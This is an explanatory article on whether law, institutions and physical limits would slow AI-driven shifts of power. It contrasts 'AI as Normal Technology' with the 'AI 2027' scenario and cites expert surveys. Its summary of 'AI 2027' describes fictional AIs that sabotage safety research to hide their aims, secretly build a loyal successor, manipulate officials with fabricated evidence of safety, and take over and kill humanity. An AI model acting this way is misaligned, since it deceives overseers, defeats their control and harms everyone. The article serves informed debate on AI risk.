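# Whether law, society and limited resources would constrain AI-driven shifts of power

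## What an AI-driven shift of power is and what could hold it back

An AI-driven shift of power is a lasting change, caused by artificial intelligence (AI), in who can get their decisions carried out across a society. Power could shift to a state, a company, a small group of people or AI systems themselves. Some forecasters expect such a change within a few years. Their critics reply that a new technology is slowed by laws, slow organisations and a public that may not want it, and that AI depends on electricity, chips and machines that take years to build. Much of the disagreement is about how long a society would take to change once a capable system exists.

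Power here means the ability to get decisions carried out. A mayor who closes a street to cars has power over it only if drivers turn back, wardens fine the ones who don't, and judges uphold the fines. Money, weapons and expertise are sources of power because they buy, compel or win this cooperation. A company can therefore double its profits without gaining power, if the government can still tax it, regulate it or break it up. Software with no legal standing can hold power in practice, if the people around it routinely act on its output and no longer know how to work without it.

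### Who could gain

A shift of power can mean three different things. The first is that one state or firm outgrows its rivals. For example, a country whose laboratories, factories and armed forces use better AI than its neighbours' could come to dictate terms to them without anyone at home breaking a law.

A person or small group could also seize control of a state by using AI in place of human supporters, which is called an AI-enabled coup. An officer who plans a coup today needs soldiers, clerks and technicians to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or reveal the plan. The worry is that AI could do their work, so the officer would no longer need their cooperation.

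AI systems may also gain control themselves. In an "AI takeover", they come to control a society's important decisions, by force or by lawful steps. People usually picture this as sudden. "Gradual disempowerment" is the slow loss of human influence as institutions come to need people less. It doesn't require a hostile AI system, and there is no obvious moment when people lose control.

Specialists in AI risk keep these apart too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts rated risks over several rounds, has separate categories for AI that pursues its own goals, the loss of human agency, and the centralisation of power. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 23.5 percent of the panel put the centralisation of power among their top three concerns out of 24, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. *Thousands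 of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 73 percent of those asked thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. The same survey listed eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have in 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. These answers aren't on the same scale, since concern combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is.

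The separation matters because a safeguard against one event may be useless against another. Competition law can stop a firm from taking over its rivals, but it can't stop a coup. Soldiers can stop a coup by refusing orders, but not a gradual shift in which ministries and companies each replace staff with software because it is cheaper. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) make a similar division between two conditions for benefiting from AI: arrangements in which humans keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and enough stability among competing actors to build those arrangements.

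### From a capable system to a changed society

Most of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, uses a definition close to this one. Language models drafted most of its text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. They found eight definitions in circulation, and the choice among them can decide a question in advance. "Transformative AI", for instance, means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. If AGI is used in that sense, it makes no sense to ask whether law or limited electricity might hold back its effects, because a system without those effects wouldn't count as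 AGI.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Researchers in the 2023 survey were divided on whether this would happen. The median respondent gave about even odds to the argument that such a loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median estimate was a 20 percent chance that progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of machines surpassing people at every task.

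Diffusion is the spread of a technology into regular use across organisations, as distinct from its invention. To show where it fits, Sarma and colleagues divide the path from AI research to social change into three stages:

- Capability: a system with a given ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- Deployment: organisations build that ability into widely used products or everyday work.
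- Social transformation: the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

The gaps between these stages can be long. After American factories began to adopt electricity, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster than electrical wiring, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, though signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might shorten the gaps by helping with its own deployment, so electrification is a weak guide to how quickly the most advanced systems will be adopted. They also point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

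The three stages describe an economy, and power could shift before the last of them. A company that keeps its best system for its own use has capability and almost no deployment, yet it might already outpace its competitors or break into their networks. A government could deploy AI in its army and police while most offices work as before. Gradual disempowerment, however, happens through wide use, so it requires extensive diffusion.

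### What a constraint can do

A constraint is anything outside an AI system's ability that delays, redirects or prevents its effects. The four kinds of constraint act at different points between the system's ability and its effects.

Legal constraints mostly apply after an AI system becomes able to do a task and before it is deployed. For example, a pharmacy may have software that always picks the right medicine and still need a licensed pharmacist to sign for each prescription. Law can also apply earlier, if a government restricts the training of powerful models.

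Organisational constraints limit what an AI system changes after an organisation has bought it. For example, an accounts department buys a program that reads invoices in seconds, but the supplier still waits for payment until Friday, when the manager signs. The department has formally deployed a capable program, but not much changes until someone redesigns the procedure.

Social constraints arise when people refuse to cooperate. If a city orders driverless buses and its drivers strike, the buses may stay in the depot even if the law permits them. Public opposition can also create legal or resource constraints, as when voters get a law passed or residents block a power line.

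Physical constraints can limit both the development of AI and its use. Training a model takes chips and electricity, so a shortage can prevent a capability from being developed. Once the model exists, using it to change the material world takes robots, factories and building sites. Even if AI designed a block of flats in an afternoon, the concrete would still need about four weeks to reach its design strength. Economists call an input a bottleneck if it is so hard to replace that its scarcity limits output, however plentiful the other inputs are.

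A constraint can prevent a shift of power, delay it, redirect it, or favour one competitor over others. A shortage of electricity for data centres could do any of these. If no country could supply enough, the shortage would prevent any shift that depended on larger AI systems. If utilities could supply enough after five years of building, it would delay the shift by up to five years. Developers might instead move their data centres to countries with spare electricity, which would give those governments leverage over them. Or one company might be rich enough to build its own generators while its competitors wait for a grid connection. The shortage would then slow AI as a whole but help that company pull ahead.

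This is why evidence that AI spreads slowly can't by itself show that a shift of power would be held back. A delay that affects everyone equally doesn't change the ranking of states and firms, and it protects people only if they use the time, for example to pass a law or to let rivals catch up. A delay that affects only those who obey the rules, or who can't afford a way around them, shifts power towards everyone else. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Sarma and colleagues cite, argues that in past technological revolutions the states that gained on their rivals were those with institutions able to spread a technology through the whole economy, whether or not they had invented it. On his account, the organisational constraints that slow the spread of AI would also determine which country benefits from it.

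### What the forecasts measure

If constraints matter, forecasts should place AI's capabilities well before their effects. The best-known evidence for such a gap comes from the series of surveys that includes the 2023 survey. Researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). A smaller group estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation ("full automation of labor"). The table below shows the year by which the pooled forecast gave each milestone a 50 percent chance. The first three rows are from the peer-reviewed version of the study, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025. The last is from a newer round, which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes.

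| Survey conducted | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The middle columns both give forecasts of capability, so the gap between them is not the time that constraints would take up between capability and transformation. For both questions, respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work, such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. Sarma and colleagues come close to treating the gap as a delay from constraints when they write that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and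 say that they don't know what accounts for it.

Grace and colleagues list some differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. The preprint suggests two further possibilities: respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or some may have answered about adoption despite being told not to. If some did answer about adoption, part of the gap reflects constraints, but nobody can tell how much.

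Other changes of wording also moved the dates. The 50 percent point for machines that can do every task was 17 years away when the surveyors named a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when they named years and asked for the probability. The dates also depend on how an analyst turns each person's few answers into a full probability distribution and then combines the distributions into a single curve. There is more than one reasonable way to do each step. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the two questions, made different choices at these steps, and arrived at 2073.

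All of these figures are old. The 2023 answers date back three years, and those behind the 2042 date were more than 18 months old when the results came out in September 2026. That round had 1,580 usable responses, a response rate of 10 percent. It probably underrepresents researchers at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, because these companies publish less than they did. The trend is still informative, with the date for every task moving 19 years closer over eight years of surveys.

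The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of specialists whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly, allows a cleaner comparison because it has forecast both what AI will be able to do and how much it will be used. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a round from spring 2026, reports that the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Portfolio reports that the panel's experts expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours in 2030. The panel therefore foresees systems that can do a programmer's full day of work, while more than four-fifths of working hours still don't involve generative AI. Some of the difference arises because software is an unusually favourable field for AI. Both numbers are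 averages of opinions, and they concern the typical workplace, so they don't show what a single well-equipped company or army could do by the same date.

### Four positions

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AGI would transform society depend more on people's views of history and technological change than on technical facts. That is plausible for the longest-range claims, but others can be checked, such as those about how quickly utilities connect data centres or whether courts hold developers to the law. Four positions on power and its limits have emerged, and they differ on both kinds of claim.

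Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that even very capable AI changes society only as fast as organisations, regulators and the public take it up. "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, represents the view that a few fast actors can get around this limit by automating AI research and using the results before the rest of society has adjusted. A third view is that power would pass to AI systems through law and trade rather than by force, as they come to own property, make contracts and earn more than people do. The last view is that checks on power have always depended on people who could refuse to cooperate, and that AI that replaces soldiers, officials and workers would remove those checks even where the laws stay the same.

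## The view that institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student there, wrote *AI as Normal Technology* for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as slowly. They think the large economic and social effects will take decades because people, organisations and laws have to change first. They don't use "normal" to mean minor, or predict that AI will stop improving. Their forecast is a median outcome, with no probabilities attached. They also argue that people can and should keep AI under control as a tool, so the forecast depends partly on people following that advice.

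### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor separate diffusion from the earlier processes of invention, which produces new AI methods, and innovation, which turns those methods into products. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Building the next large language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

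*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a later post by Narayanan and Kapoor, further divides diffusion into what individuals have to learn and what organisations or legislatures have to change. A solicitor might master the research tool in a month. But her firm bills by the hour, so clients won't pay less for faster work until the partners agree on another way to charge. Changes that need collective agreement are the hardest to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

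So a sudden advance in invention need not change society suddenly. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they still have to find out what it is good for, change their routines and learn when not to trust it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that tests of AI models make the later stages look closer than they are. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards knowledge of the law, which language models retrieve well. Automating work such as preparing court filings would change the legal profession most, but this work is hard to test because it takes judgement and has no single right answer.

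People who hold this view don't expect machines to suddenly become able to do all valuable work. Once machines can do a task cheaply, its price falls and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. AGI therefore keeps moving further away as the valuable work changes.

### Why testing takes years

Where errors can do serious harm, organisations have to test a product slowly before they rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's broadest evidence comes from *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), which they wrote with Angelina Wang and others. They compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most used regression, a decades-old statistical method, with a few hand-picked variables. More complex methods were rare, and they found no transformers, the type of model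 behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that these fields adopt new methods decades after they are invented, largely because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will behave outside its tests.

The list is better evidence that agencies use old methods than of why they use them. A court might keep its simple formula because a person's future is hard to predict by any method, and a newer model would hardly do better. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask for more research into the reasons for the lag.

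Their best-known example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from Epic, an American supplier of hospital software. It seemed highly accurate in the company's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. The prescription was an excellent clue in old records but useless as a warning on a ward, because it appeared only after a doctor had acted.

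This shows how badly a test result can mislead, but it fits less well with the claim that caution slows adoption. The title of the study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite for the failure, by Andrew Wong and colleagues in 2021, describes the tool as "widely implemented". So many hospitals were already using it when independent researchers published the evidence that it worked poorly.

Self-driving cars are a better example of slow testing. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player within hours. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and collect better data, which then improved the software. But this took more than two decades, because the developers couldn't greatly increase the number of cars on the road at each step without endangering people. Some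 faults appear only on real streets. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, describes how Waymo robotaxis once crowded into a parking lot reserved for idling and honked at one another in the middle of the night.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies that worked on self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise expanded faster, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Tesla was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny when they wrote. They believe safety caused much of the difference in commercial success, though four companies are thin evidence. If they are right, the need for safety delayed driverless cars and gave Waymo an advantage over its competitors.

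AI is also limited in what it can learn without access to people. Much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads, and privacy law or commercial caution may keep the rest from AI companies. Developers may then have to learn separately how each industry, or even each firm, works. Finding out whether a drug is safe or how a new tax affects employment requires experiments on people, which societies restrict and, in Narayanan and Kapoor's view, should restrict. Using AI to design a drug faster does not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

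This argument is strong for medicine and public policy but much weaker for work that a computer can check by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that general-purpose models have made translation software almost trivial to build. A group whose power came mainly from software could avoid many of the slow experiments. This is part of the reply that the boldest adopters set the pace, rather than the typical ones.

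### Electric factories and rising states

People who hold this view cite the slow electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David analysed in 1990, as their main historical precedent. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts gained little.

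The large gains from electricity came when owners rebuilt their factories so that machines stood in the order the work moved. Workers in the new factories had more autonomy, so managers also had to change how they supervised, hired and trained people. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so firms across many industries had to find it by experiment. Electricity offered the early owners little until they reorganised, so they weren't simply being stubborn, and a better generator wouldn't have helped much.

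If AI is similar, a better model won't by itself reorganise a hospital or a tax office. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI might help with its own deployment, but how much it could help depends on which part of the reorganisation is slow. AI could probably help draw up plans faster. It would help less in a ministry whose departments disagree about which of them should lose staff.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding uses the same reasoning to argue about which states gain from a new technology. Suppose one country invents the best AI models but only a few of its companies use them, while ordinary manufacturers, hospitals and local governments in a rival country all use models that are a year older. On Ding's account, the rival would gain more, because a country's power depends on productivity across its whole economy. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on this to argue that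 the benefits of AI aren't automatic, and that governments should invest in training, open public data and reliable electricity grids.

Ding's thesis also means that slow diffusion can shift power. If one country takes 20 years to bring AI into general use and its rival takes 40, the first could overtake the second without any sudden event. Other governments would have time to see this coming and copy what worked. They would have less time if a state used a brief lead to build a decisive weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own, so their argument doesn't cover one of the main ways a temporary lead could become lasting power.

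### Limiting power from outside

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. On this view, intelligence alone doesn't give anyone power. This distinction is also the title of Narayanan's interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

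Narayanan and Kapoor describe the route to a loss of control in two steps. AI systems first become more capable and so gain power, and people then lose control of systems that have too much of it. People who expect superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone could prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour match human intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they would intervene at the first step by limiting what even a very capable system has the power to do.

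Many of the methods come from ordinary engineering and computer security. A company can let a program check invoices but not pay them. It can make actions reversible, stop a system automatically when losses pass a set level, and inspect its records for signs of trouble. These controls work even if no one understands the system's aims. Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend that a person approve every action, because either the person soon starts approving actions without really checking them or the company loses business to a less careful competitor.

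They also expect the adoption process to filter out dangerous systems. For example, suppose someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down long before giving it anything important to do.

Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence comes from their view that AI isn't, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading someone to act against their own interest. The prediction about persuasion is narrower than it may sound. They give little weight to experiments in which people donate a small bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. Even an AI system that raised far more money than professional fundraisers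 might not refute the prediction. But a politician can gain power by persuading people to do things they don't mind doing, such as voting or signing a petition.

This view still allows for shifts in power, because external limits on an AI system don't restrain the person who owns it. Its proponents list concentration of power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding among the likely harms of AI as a normal technology, and think these deserve more attention than the catastrophic risks. They oppose policies that would confine advanced AI to a few companies, partly because such policies would concentrate power in those companies.

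### What would refute the view

Narayanan and Kapoor say that new models shouldn't change anyone's opinion of their framework much, because it predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in the essay surged, and they told the new sympathisers that they might have misunderstood it.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave a clearer test in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote for Asterisk in 2025 with the researcher Nicholas Carlini and three of the people who wrote "AI 2027". Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys "strong AGI" within a decade. The term means AI systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate with each other at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people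 do faster and more cheaply. In return, the "AI 2027" writers accept that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI arrives.

This test is less useful because it requires that someone deploy the system. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, and doubt that a company could produce it in a laboratory. They think such a system would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit the pace. An impressive system inside a company therefore wouldn't prove them wrong, and by the time strong AGI was in use, most of the chance to prepare would have passed.

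Events before 2029 may do little to settle the disagreement. Everyone who wrote the joint text thought that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive by then and that the world in early 2029 would look basically as it did in 2025. When the text was written, the three "AI 2027" authors' median estimates for the arrival of strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Everyone in the group also expected AI to match or exceed human experts on most existing tests within a few years, so record scores on those tests don't favour either side.

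The view makes two claims that are easier to test separately. The first is that AI affects society only through products, use and adaptation. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that many readers find this almost tautological, and it is hard to imagine what could refute it. The second is that those steps will take decades even when AI becomes far more capable. This could be proved wrong well before strong AGI arrives, for instance if courts, banks and hospitals start handing important decisions to new AI systems within a year or two of their release. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no example of rapid adoption in high-stakes work, and they named the adoption rate as a key measure to watch.

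They also acknowledge in the 2025 guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the loop that would drive an intelligence explosion. They don't expect self-improvement to be enough for superintelligence, because a better design can't remove limits outside the system. A company with a brilliant model would still need customers to change how they work, and in medicine it would still need clinical trials.

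### When institutions hand over decisions

An external limit works only while somebody keeps applying it. Suppose a council lets an AI system award contracts up to £10,000, and an officer must approve anything larger. After two years without a mistake, the council raises the limit to £1 million to save staff time. The system can now award much larger contracts without approval, though it never broke the original limit.

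Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect most institutions to be more careful. Poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, so they think firms will want to control it for commercial reasons, and regulation can add to the pressure. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They recognise that giving AI larger tasks from start to finish will be "an ever-present temptation", but think the added safety risks will act as a natural check.

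That check is strongest when AI makes frequent, visible mistakes. As systems become more reliable, managers have less reason to pay for supervision, and the staff who could take the work back retire or forget how to do it. The institution could become dependent on AI before any accident exposes the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of transport with social media makes this worry more serious. After a car crash, investigators can usually say whether the product failed, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Harm from social media recommendation algorithms is much harder to trace, and Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces and regulators arguably both failed there. A ministry that gradually stops questioning its AI system's advice is closer to the social media case. Governments also don't always move cautiously. New York City, apparently after too little testing, launched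 a chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

The signatories of the joint text all agree that current AI systems must not have autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They disagree about future systems. "AI 2027" expects controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor think such controls will keep working, because defenders can also use AI and can inspect the internal workings of the system they are guarding. Nobody has yet tried either approach on strong AGI. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the engineering, their argument depends on institutions keeping the limits in place, and their evidence for this is mixed.

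### How the authors read 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their framework in 2026, but with clearer exceptions. In May the journalist Derek Thompson examined it in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agreed with them about jobs, noting that American unemployment was below 5 percent, growth was ordinary, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable. He disagreed about safety because AI models develop dangerous abilities that their developers don't foresee, and he thought this could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release.

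Narayanan and Kapoor replied about two weeks later in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They explained that slow diffusion was their argument about the economy and that they had a different one about misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. A hospital may need years to change its procedures before it benefits from AI, but a criminal can attack its computers without that delay. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

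They still prefer resilience, meaning defences spread across society, to restrictions on who may have powerful AI. They see no physical bottleneck for AI comparable to the need for enriched uranium, which has made control of nuclear weapons at least partly enforceable, and they think rival states can match the most capable models within months. But they warn that governments that don't invest in resilience may have to take extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. Their slow timetable therefore depends partly on governments acting in time.

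In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan called for better evidence about the abilities of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. They and their coauthors proposed measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). In May, Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. Google also hadn't checked whether the agents copied existing software.

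They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. The 2025 joint text had described AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool that couldn't operate autonomously for long periods. That description now looks too broad, at least for software. The claim about slow diffusion can still hold, since an agent's ability to program for long periods doesn't change how a bank approves loans, but it is harder to expect that people will closely direct the work.

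In a July conference talk published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. He urged the audience to take that possibility seriously, though he denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. An August essay on this question, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", is listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* and draws on two case studies, which Kirgis and colleagues describe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases can't show how long that weakness will last. They also don't show how much faster a company could develop AI if agents did the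 engineering while its researchers chose the questions and judged the answers.

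## The view that a few fast actors can get around the limits

Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their slow timetable on hospitals, courts and factories. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks such institutions matter less than the boldest adopters.

### Who has to adopt quickly

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the summer of 2025, returns to the example of sepsis prediction tools. A hospital could use one only after its managers had met, paid the supplier, connected the software and trained the staff, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It attributes this speed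 to the generality of language models. People can consult one much as they would a junior colleague, without needing a specialist to install it, and many do so against company policy.

These figures show that individuals will bypass their institutions to get advice, but not that institutions are giving AI any authority. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT still signs the prescription. Narayanan and Kapoor had also pointed out that when 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, that use took up at most 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, because a government adviser could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. Several news outlets suspected this had happened in April 2025, when the formula behind new American tariffs matched what four popular chatbots recommended, but the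 government denied it.

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that only AI companies, the government and the military need to adopt AI quickly for power to shift. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and already do so. Politicians and their staff can change the rules that hold back everyone else. In one survey, 51 percent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in July 2025, over a year earlier than the group had expected. Kokotajlo and his colleagues concede that industry faces more barriers, especially where companies would have to build robots and refit factories.

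They also expect the research to come before the factories. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked with Kokotajlo, explains why this order matters in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He expects AI to improve mainly through software, inside existing data centres, because better researchers get more out of the same chips. AI would therefore already be far more capable than human officials by the time it first needed their permission to build anything. Sceptics imagine a slower cycle, in which slightly better AI automates slightly more of the economy, including chip factories, and the extra chips allow slightly better AI. That would take decades, because every turn of the cycle has to wait for construction and regulators.

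### From automated research to weapons

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. They based it on trends in AI, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. When they published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In the "race" ending, one of two, AI systems take over the world by 2030.

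OpenBrain begins by automating its own research. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which do as much programming as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Research on better algorithms speeds up only fourfold, because experiments still need chips. By September the next model, Agent-4, makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. OpenBrain already has the data centres for this work, and it doesn't need customers for its best models because it keeps them to itself.

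OpenBrain does need the White House to leave it alone. It briefs officials regularly, and the president's advisers talk him out of nationalising it. Competitors lobby for regulation, but too late. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to British government testers before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment, so the testers never see them.

In the autumn, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research that might expose its real aims. A whistleblower takes the story to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. OpenBrain then needs permission to continue from a committee of executives and officials, which votes six to four to keep using Agent-4 because the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. The happier ending branches off at this vote, so even in this very fast story the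 ten committee members have a real chance to stop.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 needs powerful people to trust it, and it earns their trust by being useful. Cabinet members, generals and leading members of Congress end up consulting it for hours a day. It also lobbies, trades favours and produces convincing evidence that it is safe. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. At the end of 2027 people could probably still switch it off, so it mostly follows the rules.

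Building factories takes much more cooperation. In 2028 the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones where they waive most regulations, and investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for high salaries, and Agent-5 directs their work through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. They convert existing factories to make robots, which help build more factories. Not every institution changes this quickly. New medicines move through the American drug regulator faster than ever before, but still at what the story calls an "excruciatingly slow" speed.

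Alexander thinks the AI would get what it needs because investors would be very unlikely to turn down a share in a superintelligence, and governments would help because a country that held back would fall behind its rival. AI companies could also buy factories, he argues, since OpenAI was worth more in 2025 than all American carmakers except Tesla combined. As a precedent he cites Willow Run, a bomber factory that the American government asked Ford to build during the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber every hour. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence achieves a comparable conversion in one year, though Alexander says he is sceptical of this.

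To get weapons, Agent-5 warns American commanders that China is building terrifying new ones, and the Chinese AI gives its commanders the same warning about America. Both armies put aside their reluctance to remove people from military decisions. In 2029 the two AI systems arrange a peace deal under which both countries adopt a shared successor, which is supposed to serve humanity but serves the AI systems' own aims. The successor gets permission to spread its factories into areas where people live, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

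Before that attack, the AI gains very little by force. Officials, investors, workers and generals agree to nearly every step, usually because they are afraid of China or because the AI is making them richer. *AI 2027* is therefore largely a forecast of what institutions would agree to. If they refused, the forecast would be wrong even if all its predictions about the technology came true.

The story is also compatible with slow change in most of society. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo described what 2030 might look like if people kept AI under control. He could imagine most people's lives being largely the same, with nearby zones of robot factories making everything they needed. Whoever controlled those zones could be immensely powerful, even if institutions such as hospitals had changed little.

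### How closely events have followed the scenario

In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his coauthor Eli Lifland compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the quantitative measures at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. The project later raised its estimate to about 75 percent and then gave a range of 70 to 90 percent in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*.

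Some of the early shortfall arose because the AI Futures Project had started with too high an estimate of how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. A later study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, suggested that AI tools had been slowing them down.

*AI 2027* predicts a superhuman coder in March 2027. At 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace, it would arrive between about June 2027 and the start of 2028. By this simple extrapolation, the delay so far amounts to months.

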